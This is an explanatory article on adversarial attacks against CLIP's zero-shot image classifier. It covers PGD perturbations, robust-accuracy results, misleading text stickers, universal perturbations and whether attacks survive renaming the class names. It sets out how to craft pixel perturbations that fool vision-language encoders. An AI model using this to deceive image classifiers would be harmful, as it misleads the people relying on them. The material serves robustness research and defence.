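# Adversarial examples in CLIP zero-shot image classification, and whether they survive a change of class names

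## How CLIP classifies images by comparing them with written class names

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021, is a model that scores how well an image and a piece of text match. To classify a photograph as a cat or a dog, CLIP scores it against the phrases "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the phrase with the higher score gives the class. A user can therefore build an image classifier by writing a list of class names, without collecting labelled images or training a model. CLIP's image network is also used in larger systems such as LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures.

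Like other neural networks for images, CLIP makes mistakes on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately altered to cause a mistake, often too faintly for a person to notice. Early research on adversarial examples dealt with classifiers that have a fixed list of classes. CLIP's classes are written names, so they can be replaced with synonyms. One can alter a picture of a cat until CLIP classifies it as a dog, then replace the class name "dog" with "hound" and check whether CLIP classifies the picture as a hound.

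### Two encoders and one training task

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into lists of numbers of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP that robustness researchers often use, embeddings have 512 dimensions. Its image encoder is a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and processes them together. Its text encoder is also a transformer. In the code repository for OpenAI's *CLIP*, the text encoder accepts up to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a class "name" can be a single word or a long descriptive sentence.

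To compare an image x with a text t, CLIP scales both embeddings to length one and takes their dot product. The result is the cosine similarity:

s(x, t) = u(x) · v(t)

Here u(x) is the scaled image embedding and v(t) is the scaled text embedding. The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

In an untrained model these similarities mean nothing. The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes training on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. Training goes through the pairs in batches of 32,768. In each batch the encoders embed every image and every text, which gives a table of about 1.07 billion similarities. Only the 32,768 entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The task is to pick out, for each image, the caption that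 came with it, and for each caption its image. For image i the loss is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(s(xᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all captions in the batch. The temperature τ is a positive number that training adjusts along with the networks. A second loss compares each caption with all the images in the batch, and training minimises the average of the two losses.

The word "contrastive" refers to what this loss does to the embeddings. Differentiating Lᵢ gives the direction in which a training step pushes the image embedding (leaving aside the rescaling to length one):

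(1/τ) · [ v(tᵢ) − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ v(tⱼ) ]

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that the model currently gives to caption j for image i. The image moves towards its own caption and away from a weighted average of all the captions in the batch. Captions with a high probability weigh most in that average. A photo of a spaniel thus gets almost no push from a caption about a bridge, and a strong one from a caption about a terrier.

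OpenAI had first tried training the model to generate each image's caption. The company's announcement post, *CLIP*, reports that the contrastive task was four to ten times more efficient, measured by later accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Neither task uses a list of classes. The captions are whatever people wrote next to their pictures, and the paper's illustration uses "Pepper the aussie pup".

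### From class names to a prediction

Zero-shot classification applies the two trained encoders to a new set of classes with no training on that set. The procedure has six steps.

1. Put each class name into a template, a sentence with a gap in it, such as "a photo of a {label}".
2. Run each sentence through the text encoder and scale the embedding to length one. This needs doing only once for a given list of classes.
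3. Run the image through the image encoder and scale its embedding in the same way.
4. Take the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each text embedding.
5. Divide the similarities by the temperature and apply the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to one.
6. Choose the class with the highest probability.

As a formula, in the form that Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, give it, the probability of class k among C candidate texts is

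p(k | x) = exp(s(x, tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, tⱼ)/τ),  with j running from 1 to C

This is the same fraction as in the training loss, with the class sentences in place of the captions. In OpenAI's code, dividing by the temperature means multiplying each similarity by 100.

Take a photo of a cat and three classes, with invented similarities:

| Text | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
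| a photo of a cat | 0.27 | 27 | 95.2% |
| a photo of a dog | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| a photo of a truck | 0.19 | 19 | 0.03% |

The similarities look low for a correct match, but values in this range are normal for CLIP because image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the space (the "modality gap"). The prediction depends on the differences between the classes' similarities. Without the factor of 100, the same three similarities would give 34.6%, 33.5% and 31.9%. The temperature changes how confident the prediction looks, but not which class comes first. At CLIP's setting, a lead of 0.03 is enough to make the prediction look very confident.

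The top-scoring text can lead by only a small margin in cosine similarity. In the example in OpenAI's repository, CLIP compares a picture of its own design diagram with the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and assigns them probabilities of 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. Reversing the softmax shows that "a diagram" led "a dog" by only about 0.055 in cosine similarity.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name. Captions on the internet are seldom single words, so a sentence is closer to the text encoder's training data. Context also helps with ambiguous names. ImageNet, for example, contains both the bird and the machine called a "crane". In a dataset of pets, a "boxer" is a dog, but the word alone could mean an athlete. For ImageNet, the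 researchers also combined 80 templates by averaging the embeddings for each class. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy with no ImageNet training examples.

### Words as the decision boundary

An ordinary image classifier ends in a layer with one output unit per class. Each unit has its own weights, learned from labelled images, and the unit with the highest output determines the predicted class. The class names play no part in the calculation, so renaming the "dog" unit "hound" changes none of the outputs. Adding a class requires new labelled images, a new output layer and more training.

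In CLIP the text embeddings do the work of those weights. OpenAI describes the result as a linear classifier on top of CLIP's image features, one that the text encoder produces from the names. The boundary between two classes is easy to write down. CLIP prefers "cat" to "dog" when

u(x) · [ v("a photo of a cat") − v("a photo of a dog") ] > 0

so the boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the difference between the two text embeddings. Replace "dog" with "hound" and that difference changes, and the surface tilts. The image encoder and the image embedding u(x) stay the same. Suppose that in the example above the cat photo has a similarity of 0.22 with "a photo of a hound", against 0.24 for "dog". The probability of "cat" then rises from 95.2% to 99.3%, though nothing about the picture has changed.

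Adding a single class name can change how CLIP classifies many images. In one test, OpenAI gave CLIP labels that mixed racial categories with terms such as "criminal" and "animal", and CLIP put about 32.3% of the images of people aged up to 20 into the offensive classes. When OpenAI added the class "child", the rate fell to about 8.7%. OpenAI also warns that CLIP can be sensitive to wording and sometimes needs trial and error to perform well.

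Because the class names can be changed freely, an experimenter can keep an image exactly the same, change only the names, and see how this affects the classification.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and robust accuracy

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the classifier label x + r as l. They found such changes for every network and every image they tried. In one demonstration, they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label several unrelated pictures "ostrich", though the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals.

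The change r is the perturbation. Much of the later work fixes its maximum size in advance and tests whether any perturbation within that limit causes an error. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) defines an image z as adversarial for an original image x with true class y if z differs from x by no more than ε and the text with the highest cosine similarity to z belongs to a class other than y. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Here, it applies to each pixel value separately. Digital images usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 lets a value of 120 move no further than 119 or 121.

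The definition only makes sense if the budget is small, because with unlimited changes one could paint a dog over the cat, and "dog" would be the right answer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses 8/255 for the tiny images of CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Changes within these limits should leave the true class the same. Tests on CLIP often use smaller budgets, and Cui and colleagues use 2/255 by default.

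An untargeted attack succeeds if the image is classified as any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it is classified as a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, draws this distinction in its guide to attacks on machine learning, and calls an attack "white-box" when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Such an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the scores and adjust the image accordingly, usually with a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). Targeted attacks are more informative for testing a change of class names because they give a specific prediction to check. If the attacker aimed at "dog" and that class is renamed "hound", the image should now be classified as "hound". After an untargeted attack, one can still check whether the right answer returns, but there is no chosen wrong class to check for.

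The usual summary figure is robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the share of images that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Calculating it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. This count is an upper bound, since a better attack might have caused more errors, and a weak attack can make a fragile model look safe. For the original CLIP, this uncertainty hardly matters. Cui and colleagues tested the ViT-B/32 version on 16 datasets and measured an average accuracy of 65.60% on unaltered images and 0.35% under attack at 2/255, so the true robust accuracy is between 0% and 0.35%.

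### The two questions

In January 2021, about a week after CLIP's release, the machine-learning researcher Stanislav Fort published a short experiment, *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*. Fort asked whether adversarial examples exist for CLIP and whether they still work when the class descriptions change, for instance from "dog" to "hound".

The second question, whether adversarial images survive a change of class names, has no counterpart for an ordinary classifier. It arises for CLIP because an image is adversarial only relative to a particular list of class texts. A new list makes a new classifier with different boundaries, so an image optimised against the old boundaries may no longer be misclassified.

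In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the more demanding question of whether images that an attacker has optimised against one template still mislead CLIP when richer descriptions replace it, such as a sentence that likens a platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill. This also matters in practice, because the person who alters an image may not know which words someone else will later use to classify it.

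A perturbation that makes CLIP label an image as a dog might exploit a peculiarity of the exact embedding of "a photo of a dog", in which case a different wording should restore the correct label. Or it might move the image embedding towards the region where the text encoder puts descriptions of dogs in general. The error should then survive a change to "hound", and perhaps even to "a four legged creature that barks".

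## How a perturbation changes CLIP's answer, and how often it succeeds

An attacker who wants CLIP to label a photo of a cat "dog" first chooses class names and computes their text embeddings, as any user would. The attacker then changes only the pixels, keeping the text embeddings and the weights of both encoders fixed. This requires a loss, which is a number that falls as CLIP gets closer to the intended mistake, and a way to lower it within the perturbation budget.

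### Projected gradient descent

PGD lowers the loss in many small steps. Dong, Zhang and colleagues, in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), start from the original image plus a trace of random noise and then repeat a single update. For a loss L that the attacker wants to lower, the update is

xₙ₊₁ = Π[ xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₙ)) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then returns any value that has moved outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 2/255 and steps of 1/255, a value of 120 can rise to 121 and then to 122. A third step up would make it 123, so the projection returns it to 122.

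When the limit applies to each pixel value separately, the best small step uses only the sign of the gradient and ignores its size, because every value then contributes as much as the limit allows. This step lowers the loss by roughly α times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. ViT-B/32 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 values, so the total can be large even when each contribution is negligible. A change too faint to see can therefore have a big effect on the embedding.

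By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of two factors:

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂u

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the image embedding u with respect to the pixels, and it depends only on the image encoder. The loss and the class names affect the gradient only through ∂L/∂u, which sets the direction in which the attack pushes the embedding. The image encoder determines how far a small change in the pixels can move the embedding in that direction.

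### Why the choice of loss matters

For a targeted attack the usual loss is the cross-entropy towards the target class l:

L = −log p(l | x)

Lowering it raises the probability of "dog". Differentiating gives the push on the image embedding (leaving aside, again, the rescaling to length one):

(1/τ) · [ v(tₗ) − Σₖ pₖ v(tₖ) ]

CLIP's training uses the same expression, with the true caption in place of the target's sentence, but adjusts the encoders, whereas the attacker changes only the picture. Since the probabilities add up to one, the bracket also equals the sum of pₖ · [v(tₗ) − v(tₖ)]. The embedding therefore moves towards the target and away from each of the other names in proportion to that name's current probability. If CLIP labels a photo "cat" with 95.2% probability and the target is "dog", the embedding moves almost entirely along v("dog") − v("cat"), directly towards the boundary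 between the two classes.

An attacker with no particular wrong class in mind can instead lower the similarity with the true class y:

L = s(x, t_y) = u(x) · v(t_y)

Now the push is simply −v(t_y). It points away from "cat" whatever the other names are, and towards nothing in particular.

As Cui and colleagues note, a shift Δu of the image embedding changes its similarity with a text t by v(t) · Δu, and changes the lead of text i over text j by [v(tᵢ) − v(tⱼ)] · Δu. Only the leads decide the class. In the cat photo example, the similarities are 0.27 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.19 for "truck", and the text embedding of "cat" has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with that of "dog" and 0.7 with that of "truck" (all these numbers are invented). The difference between the "cat" and "dog" embeddings then has a length of about 0.45, so a shift of about 0.07 in the direction from "cat" to "dog" closes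 the gap of 0.03. This shift turns the image embedding by roughly four degrees.

Moving straight away from "cat" is much less efficient, because it lowers the similarity with "dog" almost as fast. After a shift of 0.28, which is four times as long, the similarities are −0.010 for "cat", −0.012 for "dog" and −0.006 for "truck". CLIP therefore chooses "truck", although "dog" was the runner-up at the start.

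Robustness tests mostly use something in between. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, describe the usual attack as raising the cross-entropy of the true class, which lowers its probability. The push is then

(1/τ) · Σₖ pₖ · [ v(tₖ) − v(t_y) ],  with k running over the wrong classes

This leads away from the true name and towards whichever other names are currently most likely, so for the cat photo it is in practice an attack towards "dog". That class came from the list of names rather than from the attacker's choice, and another list could have produced a different one.

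Although attacked images are finely tuned, Xing and colleagues found that faint random noise moves their embeddings less than those of unaltered images. They added noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 to each pixel value and measured how far each embedding moved relative to its own length. Only stronger noise moved the attacked images' embeddings far. Xing and colleagues call this resistance to faint noise "false stability" and use it in a defence as a sign that an image may have been attacked.

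In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) took a picture of a valley that an attack had made CLIP label a "stupa", a domed Buddhist monument, and compared it with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and 10,000 other words. The top-ranked wrong names had abnormally high similarity to the attacked picture, but the unaltered photo showed no such spike. This finding and the previous one suggest that these attacks carry an image well past the decision boundary.

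### Fort's demonstration in January 2021

The first demonstration of adversarial examples on CLIP was much simpler than today's tests. Fort used the tiny images of CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include "airplane", "deer" and "frog", and gave CLIP the class names without a template. CLIP classified 87.37% of the test images correctly, slightly fewer than a small network can after training on CIFAR-10 itself.

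Fort picked a wrong class, computed the cross-entropy towards it and followed the gradient with a step size of 0.1, a value he says he chose at random. He stopped when the probability of the wrong class was as high as he wanted. That probability typically passed 90% in fewer than 100 steps, and he found it "generally very easy to flip a class to another".

Fort's post gives no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. He stopped when CLIP was confident enough, and he describes the altered pictures as perceptually similar to the originals. He also gives no success rate over the test set. His evidence is a handful of examples, such as an airplane that CLIP labels a frog, plus his general experience of running the attack. This is enough to show that adversarial examples for CLIP exist and are easy to find, but not how small the changes can be. His finding that the errors carried over to new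 class names is based on the same kind of images.

### Handwritten names against pixels

In early March 2021 OpenAI demonstrated a cruder way to mislead CLIP, which classified an apple as an iPod when a note with the word "iPod" was stuck to it. Some readers remarked that adversarial examples had become very easy to make. Two days later Fort published *Pixels still beat text*, which tested how such notes compare with pixel perturbations.

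Fort wrote the ten CIFAR-10 class names by hand, scanned them and pasted them over the test images as stickers. When every image carried its correct name, CLIP's accuracy on the 10,000 images rose from 87.37% to 100%. Fort could still change CLIP's answer for an image with a correct sticker to any other class by adding a perturbation that is very hard to see. A wrong sticker would change the answer to the word written on it, and a perturbation would then change it just as easily to a third class. When Fort alternated the two, pasting on "truck" and then attacking towards "dog", CLIP's answer matched the most recent change.

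High accuracy on ordinary images therefore does not indicate robustness. The sticker raises the probability CLIP assigns to the correct class, but the perturbation can shift the embedding more than the sticker does.

Fort also varied which pixels the attack could change. In one example, a sticker reading "deer" had made CLIP classify a bird as a deer. An attack on the whole picture then gave "automobile" a probability of 98%, and an attack on everything except the sticker gave 96%. When only the sticker's pixels could change, the same perturbation budget often failed to change the class. The written word seems harder to corrupt than the picture around it, though Fort points out that the sticker's small area could explain this. When he moved attacked stickers onto new images, the word and the perturbation each slightly raised the probability of their class, but CLIP still chose the class of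 the object in the picture. A perturbation computed for one picture with a sticker had little effect on another.

Stickers and pixel perturbations can both produce a wrong label, but they work differently. A sticker with a word on it works because CLIP treats the word as evidence of what the picture shows. It changes a small part of the image by a lot, anyone can see and read it, and making one takes a pen and no knowledge of the model. A pixel perturbation changes nearly every value by very little, leaves the picture looking the same to a person, and usually requires gradients from the model or a similar one. Fort would not call the sticker a traditional adversarial attack, and it isn't one under a definition that limits the change in each value to a few 255ths.

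Protection against pixel attacks does not seem to help against stickers with misleading words either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests CLIP models on RTA-100, a set of photographs of objects with such words attached. A "robust" CLIP, built to withstand adversarial images, classified only 31.6% of them correctly, fewer than the original CLIP.

### Robust accuracy of the original CLIP

Later tests, unlike Fort's, use a fixed perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues attacked CLIP ViT-B/32 on 15 datasets, using 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255. Average accuracy fell from 64.90% to 7.21%.

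Accuracy under attack varied widely between datasets. CLIP kept 38.50% accuracy on STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, and 22.04% on Caltech-101, another set of common objects. It kept 1.48% on ImageNet, 0.27% on a set of car models, and 0% on a set of aircraft models. STL-10 and the two Caltech datasets account for more than two thirds of the 7.21% average.

Part of the reason is probably that a list of 1,000 classes, or of car models that differ in a few details, includes a similar wrong class for almost every picture. A small shift in the image's embedding is then enough to change CLIP's answer. But a short list doesn't help if CLIP can hardly tell the classes apart. PCAM has only two classes, tissue with a tumour and tissue without. CLIP scored 52.26% on its unaltered images, little better than guessing, and 0.08% under attack.

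Two tests of the same model at the same budget can also disagree. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports 4.0% robust accuracy for ViT-B/32 on datasets of general objects, after 10 steps of PGD at 1/255. In Dong and colleagues' test, the corresponding six datasets average about 15%, even after 20 steps. The difference may come from the temperature, which the probability formula in Dong and colleagues' paper leaves out. If their attack left it out too, the softmax would be nearly flat, and the attack would push towards the average of all the class names instead of the nearest rival. Whatever the cause, the higher figure overstates the model's robustness, because accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound.

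AutoAttack is a standard collection of stronger attacks, including APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Testers usually run APGD with two losses. One is cross-entropy, and the other divides the gap between the true class's score and a rival's by the spread among the top scores, which keeps the gradient from vanishing when the model is very confident. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under every attack. In the CLIPure tests, Zhang and colleagues ran 100 iterations at 2/255 on 1,000 images from each of 13 datasets. Accuracy across the datasets fell from 73.1% to 0.0%. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, was the only one with any correct classifications after the attack, at 0.1%.

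| Test | CLIP version | Attack | Budget | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 15 datasets | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 20 steps | 1/255 | 64.90% | 7.21% |
| *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, general objects | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 10 steps | 1/255 | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, general objects | ViT-L/14 | PGD, 10 steps | 1/255 | 83.7% | 4.0% |
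| Cui and colleagues, 16 datasets | ViT-B/32 | APGD, two losses, 20 steps each | 2/255 | 65.60% | 0.35% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 13 datasets | ViT-L/14 | APGD, 100 steps | 2/255 | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet | ViT-bigG/14 | APGD, 100 steps | 4/255 | 80.4% | 0.0% |

At larger perturbation budgets, even basic PGD can reduce CLIP's accuracy to almost zero. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), 10 steps of PGD at 4/255 reduced accuracy from 85.08% to 0.00% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.41% to 0.04% on STL-10, the dataset on which CLIP had been most robust at 1/255.

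### Larger and newer models

Larger CLIP models are no more resistant to attack than smaller ones. ViT-L/14 has nearly three times as many parameters as ViT-B/32 and classifies unaltered images much better, yet both scored 4.0% on general objects at 1/255. On specialised datasets, the larger model scored lower under attack, at 0.3% compared with 6.6%. Zhang and colleagues tested eight versions of CLIP on ImageNet, with 102 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 59.7% for the smallest to 80.4% for the largest, but all eight scored 0.0% at 4/255. Five models from related families also scored 0.0%: two versions of EVA2-CLIP and two of CLIPA, both of which refine CLIP's training recipe, and one of CoCa, which adds a text generator to the contrastive task.

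SigLIP, a widely used successor to CLIP, replaces the softmax over the whole batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-text pair during training, but it is still vulnerable. Cui and colleagues tested several models on retrieval, where the model has to find the caption that belongs to a given image. On the Flickr30k dataset, SigLIP ranked a correct caption first for 88.3% of the unaltered images and for 1.0% after PGD at 2/255. The figure fell from 82.6% to 0.3% for CLIP ViT-B/16, and from 89.1% to 6.9% for a large CoCa model. CoCa did best of the three under attack, but plain PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, which reduced a smaller CoCa's accuracy on ImageNet to zero at 4/255.

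*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* found that SigLIP 2, the next version of SigLIP, beat CLIP on nearly all the difficult image sets, including ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. However, nobody had optimised those images against SigLIP 2 using its gradients. CLIP's larger versions also do better on ordinary images but are no more resistant to PGD, so this result gives little reason to expect SigLIP 2 to withstand a pixel attack.

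### One perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image and need full access to the model. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single perturbation, added to every image, can cause errors in models that were not used to compute it.

The untargeted loss is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered image and the original. Lowering it moves the altered image's embedding away from the original in any direction. The attack averages this loss over several CLIP-type encoders, concentrating at each step on those that the current perturbation fools least. With 64 encoders to choose from, the resulting perturbation removed on average 75.6% of the original zero-shot accuracy across eight datasets and nine encoders not used to create it, including SigLIP. With a single encoder, the figure was 48.4%.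 The perturbation also affected models that describe images in sentences, reducing caption quality on one standard dataset by 29.6% for LLaVA and 64.1% for BLIP2.

Because the perturbation is so general, it needs a budget of 12/255, six times the 2/255 at which an attack tailored to one image and one model almost always succeeds. Even then, it leaves about a quarter of the accuracy intact. But its loss contains no class names, so the errors it causes cannot depend on a quirk in the wording of one list. They must come from something that many image encoders have in common. Huang and colleagues also describe a targeted version, which raises the similarity of every image to one text the attacker chooses.

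When enlarged for viewing, many of the untargeted perturbations look like buildings with scraps of nonsensical lettering, and this pattern becomes clearer when more encoders are used to compute them. However, the words that CLIP encoders match most closely with these patterns include unrelated ones such as "cheese", and not words for buildings. The training data also affects how perturbations look, so those computed on encoders trained with satellite and aerial pictures resemble such pictures.

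## The 2021 relabelling experiment and how to measure transfer

Fort's January 2021 relabelling experiment uses two lists of names for the same classes. List A might contain "cat", "dog" and "car", and list B "kitty", "hound" and "automobile".

1. Take an image and note the class that CLIP chooses from list A, say "cat".
2. Pick another class from list A, say "dog", and perturb the image with gradient steps until CLIP chooses that class confidently.
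3. Leave both pictures as they are, replace list A with list B, and classify them again.

If the perturbation transfers, CLIP labels the original "kitty" and the perturbed picture "hound".

Fort explains the idea with a cat and a dog, but the examples he shows start from an image of an airplane in CIFAR-10. With the new class names, CLIP classified the airplane image he had altered to be classified as a "frog" as a "toad".

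Fort then tried descriptions that avoid the class name, such as replacing "cat" with "a domesticated feline creature that eats mice and meows". In his example, he perturbed an image of an airplane towards "deer". With the descriptions as class names, CLIP matched the original image with "vehicle that flies in the air" and the perturbed one with "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". Fort adds that perturbations carry over to such descriptions "to a much lower extent" than to synonyms.

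### Fort's interpretation and its evidence

Fort concluded that the perturbed image looks to the classifier like "the broad concept of e.g. a dog", and that the error is not a "brittle quirk of the model". This conclusion contains two claims that need different amounts of evidence. One is that the error doesn't depend on the exact class name used in the attack. A single clear case is enough to show that this can happen, and Fort has such cases.

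The claim about a broad concept is a stronger one, and "toad" gives it little support, because a text encoder may place "frog" and "toad" so close together that an attack aimed at one would almost certainly work for the other. The antlers example is better evidence because the description doesn't contain the word "deer". But Fort saw much less transfer with long descriptions, and Zhang and colleagues likewise report in their 2026 work on semantic-aware fine-tuning that images optimised against one template may fail to fool CLIP when richer text replaces it.

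Fort gives no transfer rate. He does not report how many perturbed images he reclassified with the new names or how many of them kept the wrong class, so neither side of his "much lower" comparison has a number. He also does not specify the perturbation budget or the version of CLIP he attacked. He measured accuracy on the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images only with the original class names, so it is unclear how well CLIP classifies them with the long descriptions. His post links to a notebook that readers can use to generate more examples. In March 2021 Fort repeated the finding in his post on stickers, again without a rate.

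### Defining the transfer rate

To measure transfer, number the classes from 1 to C, and give class k the name aₖ in list A and bₖ in list B. Let A(x) be the class that CLIP chooses for image x with list A, and B(x) its choice with list B. An attack aimed at a wrong class l turns x into x′. The transfer rate under relabelling is

T = (number of images with A(x′) = l and B(x′) = l) / (number of images with A(x′) = l)

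The denominator leaves out attacks that failed with the old names, because they produced no error that could carry over.

A perturbation that does not transfer can still cause an error. With list B, CLIP may return to the true class, in which case the new names have undone the attack, or it may choose a third class, which is not the attacker's target but is still wrong. Anyone hoping to defend CLIP by rewording the class names needs to know how often it returns to the true class, which T does not measure. A good test therefore reports the shares of images that CLIP assigns to the target class, the true class and any other class.

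Factors that have little to do with the perturbation can also raise or lower T. The new names may change CLIP's predictions on ordinary images, some hits occur by chance, and T depends on how far the attacker pushed each image.

### What renaming does to ordinary images

If CLIP labels an unaltered photo "cat" with list A but "hound" with list B, a perturbation towards "dog" will almost certainly seem to transfer, even though CLIP already chose "hound" without it. To avoid this, the test should include only images that CLIP classifies correctly with both lists before the attack.

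"Correctly" has to mean that CLIP assigns the true class. Fort started from whatever class CLIP assigned, and CLIP misclassifies 12.63% of the CIFAR-10 test images. For example, his March post includes a picture of a frog that CLIP classifies as a bird. An attack that changed its label from "bird" to "frog" would correct a mistake, so it would be unsurprising if CLIP also classified the result as "toad".

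The number of images this control removes depends on the new names. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, asked ChatGPT for synonyms of each class name and switched to the one that occurs most often in the training captions, so that "cash machine" became "ATM". The switch raised the accuracy of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, from 68.0% to 76.6% on a set of flower photographs, but only from 62.9% to 63.6% on ImageNet.

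Those gains depended on filtering the synonyms. Parashar and colleagues kept a synonym only if the text encoder placed it closer to its own class name than to any other. ChatGPT had suggested "big cat" for "tiger", for example, which CLIP could confuse with ImageNet's "tabby cat". Without the filter, accuracy fell to 50.5% on ImageNet, and from 86.7% with the original names to 39.9% on a set of cat and dog breeds. A poorly chosen list B can thus make CLIP misclassify more than half of the unaltered photos.

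The filter selects new names whose embeddings lie near the old ones, and a perturbation should transfer most easily to these names. Experimenters who use the filter should report how similar the two lists are, because a high transfer rate between nearly identical embeddings is unsurprising.

Ambiguous names like "crane" cause trouble here too. *Leveraging Cross-Modal Neighbor Representation for Improved CLIP Classification* (2024) points out that an automatic search for synonyms of the cat breeds "Bombay" and "Siamese" can return words unrelated to cats. Parisot, Yang and McDonagh (2023), in *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models*, identify highly technical names as another common cause of poor accuracy.

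Renaming a single class can greatly change how accurately a model recognises it. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) compared ImageNet's original class names, which come from the dictionary-like database WordNet, with the names OpenAI wrote for CLIP. OpenCLIP recognised 0% of the images of sorrel horses when the class was named "sorrel", which is also a plant, and 98% when it was named "common sorrel horse". Replacing "canoe" with "kayak" raised accuracy on that class from 48% to 100%, because every "canoe" image in the validation set shows a kayak.

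Renaming one class also affects accuracy on similar classes. When Kisel and colleagues changed "coffeemaker" to "coffeepot", accuracy rose from 50% to 72% for "espresso machine", whose name they had not changed.

OpenAI renamed ImageNet's "nail" class to "metal nail" because CLIP took "nail" to mean a fingernail, according to *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022). In *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022), Ge, Ren and colleagues then found that CLIP classified 91% of the "screw" images as "metal nail". They blame the inconsistent naming, since one name mentions metal and the other doesn't. A transfer test therefore has to check each original image against the complete new list, because a name that suits its own class can still cause images of another class to be misclassified.

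Newer models are still sensitive to names, though less so on average. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested SigLIP 2 on ImageNet in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*. With bare class names, accuracy was 81.08% using WordNet's names and 83.48% using OpenAI's. Accuracy also varied with the template. With nearly the same OpenAI names, it was 84.53% for "itap of a {label}" (internet shorthand for "I took a picture") and 79.94% for "a origami {label}".

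Two templates can have similar average accuracy and still give different answers on many images. When Volkov and colleagues picked the best template for each image after the fact, accuracy reached 91.96%. So for at least 7% of the images, the "itap" template gives a wrong answer and another template gives the right one. It is also hard to predict which wording will help. The origami template was the most accurate for "polecat", at 84% against 52% for the next best, even though ImageNet has no origami polecats.

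Ge and colleagues used this instability to flag predictions that were likely to be wrong. They classified each ImageNet picture with different sets of templates, and also mirrored it from left to right. CLIP was right on only 21.58% of the images where its answer changed, compared with 64.18% of all images. Many of the images whose classification changes with renaming are therefore ones that CLIP was getting wrong anyway, and a transfer test loses little by dropping them.

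### Descriptions without a class name

Fort's long descriptions also require a check of how accurately CLIP classifies real photos of the target class using list B. If CLIP cannot match a real deer to "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", we cannot expect it to match that description to an airplane perturbed to look like a deer. The accuracy on real photos is therefore a rough ceiling for transfer.

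Baron, Tankel and colleagues measured how well CLIP classifies images from descriptions alone in *Real Classification by Description* (2024). They had a language model describe each class, then replaced the class name wherever it appeared with a general word such as "bird". They tried both free-form sentences about the whole object and short phrases that each name one part and one attribute. The table compares their results for CLIP ViT-B/32 with those for synonyms.

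| Source | New names | Images | Accuracy, old names | Accuracy, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parashar and colleagues | Frequent synonyms, filtered | Pet breeds | 86.7% | 88.8% |
| Parashar and colleagues | Frequent synonyms, unfiltered | Pet breeds | 86.7% | 39.9% |
| Parashar and colleagues | Frequent synonyms, unfiltered | Textures | 54.5% | 10.9% |
| Baron and colleagues | Free-form descriptions | Pet breeds | 81.6% | 42.9% |
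| Baron and colleagues | Short descriptions | Pet breeds | 81.6% | 16.0% |
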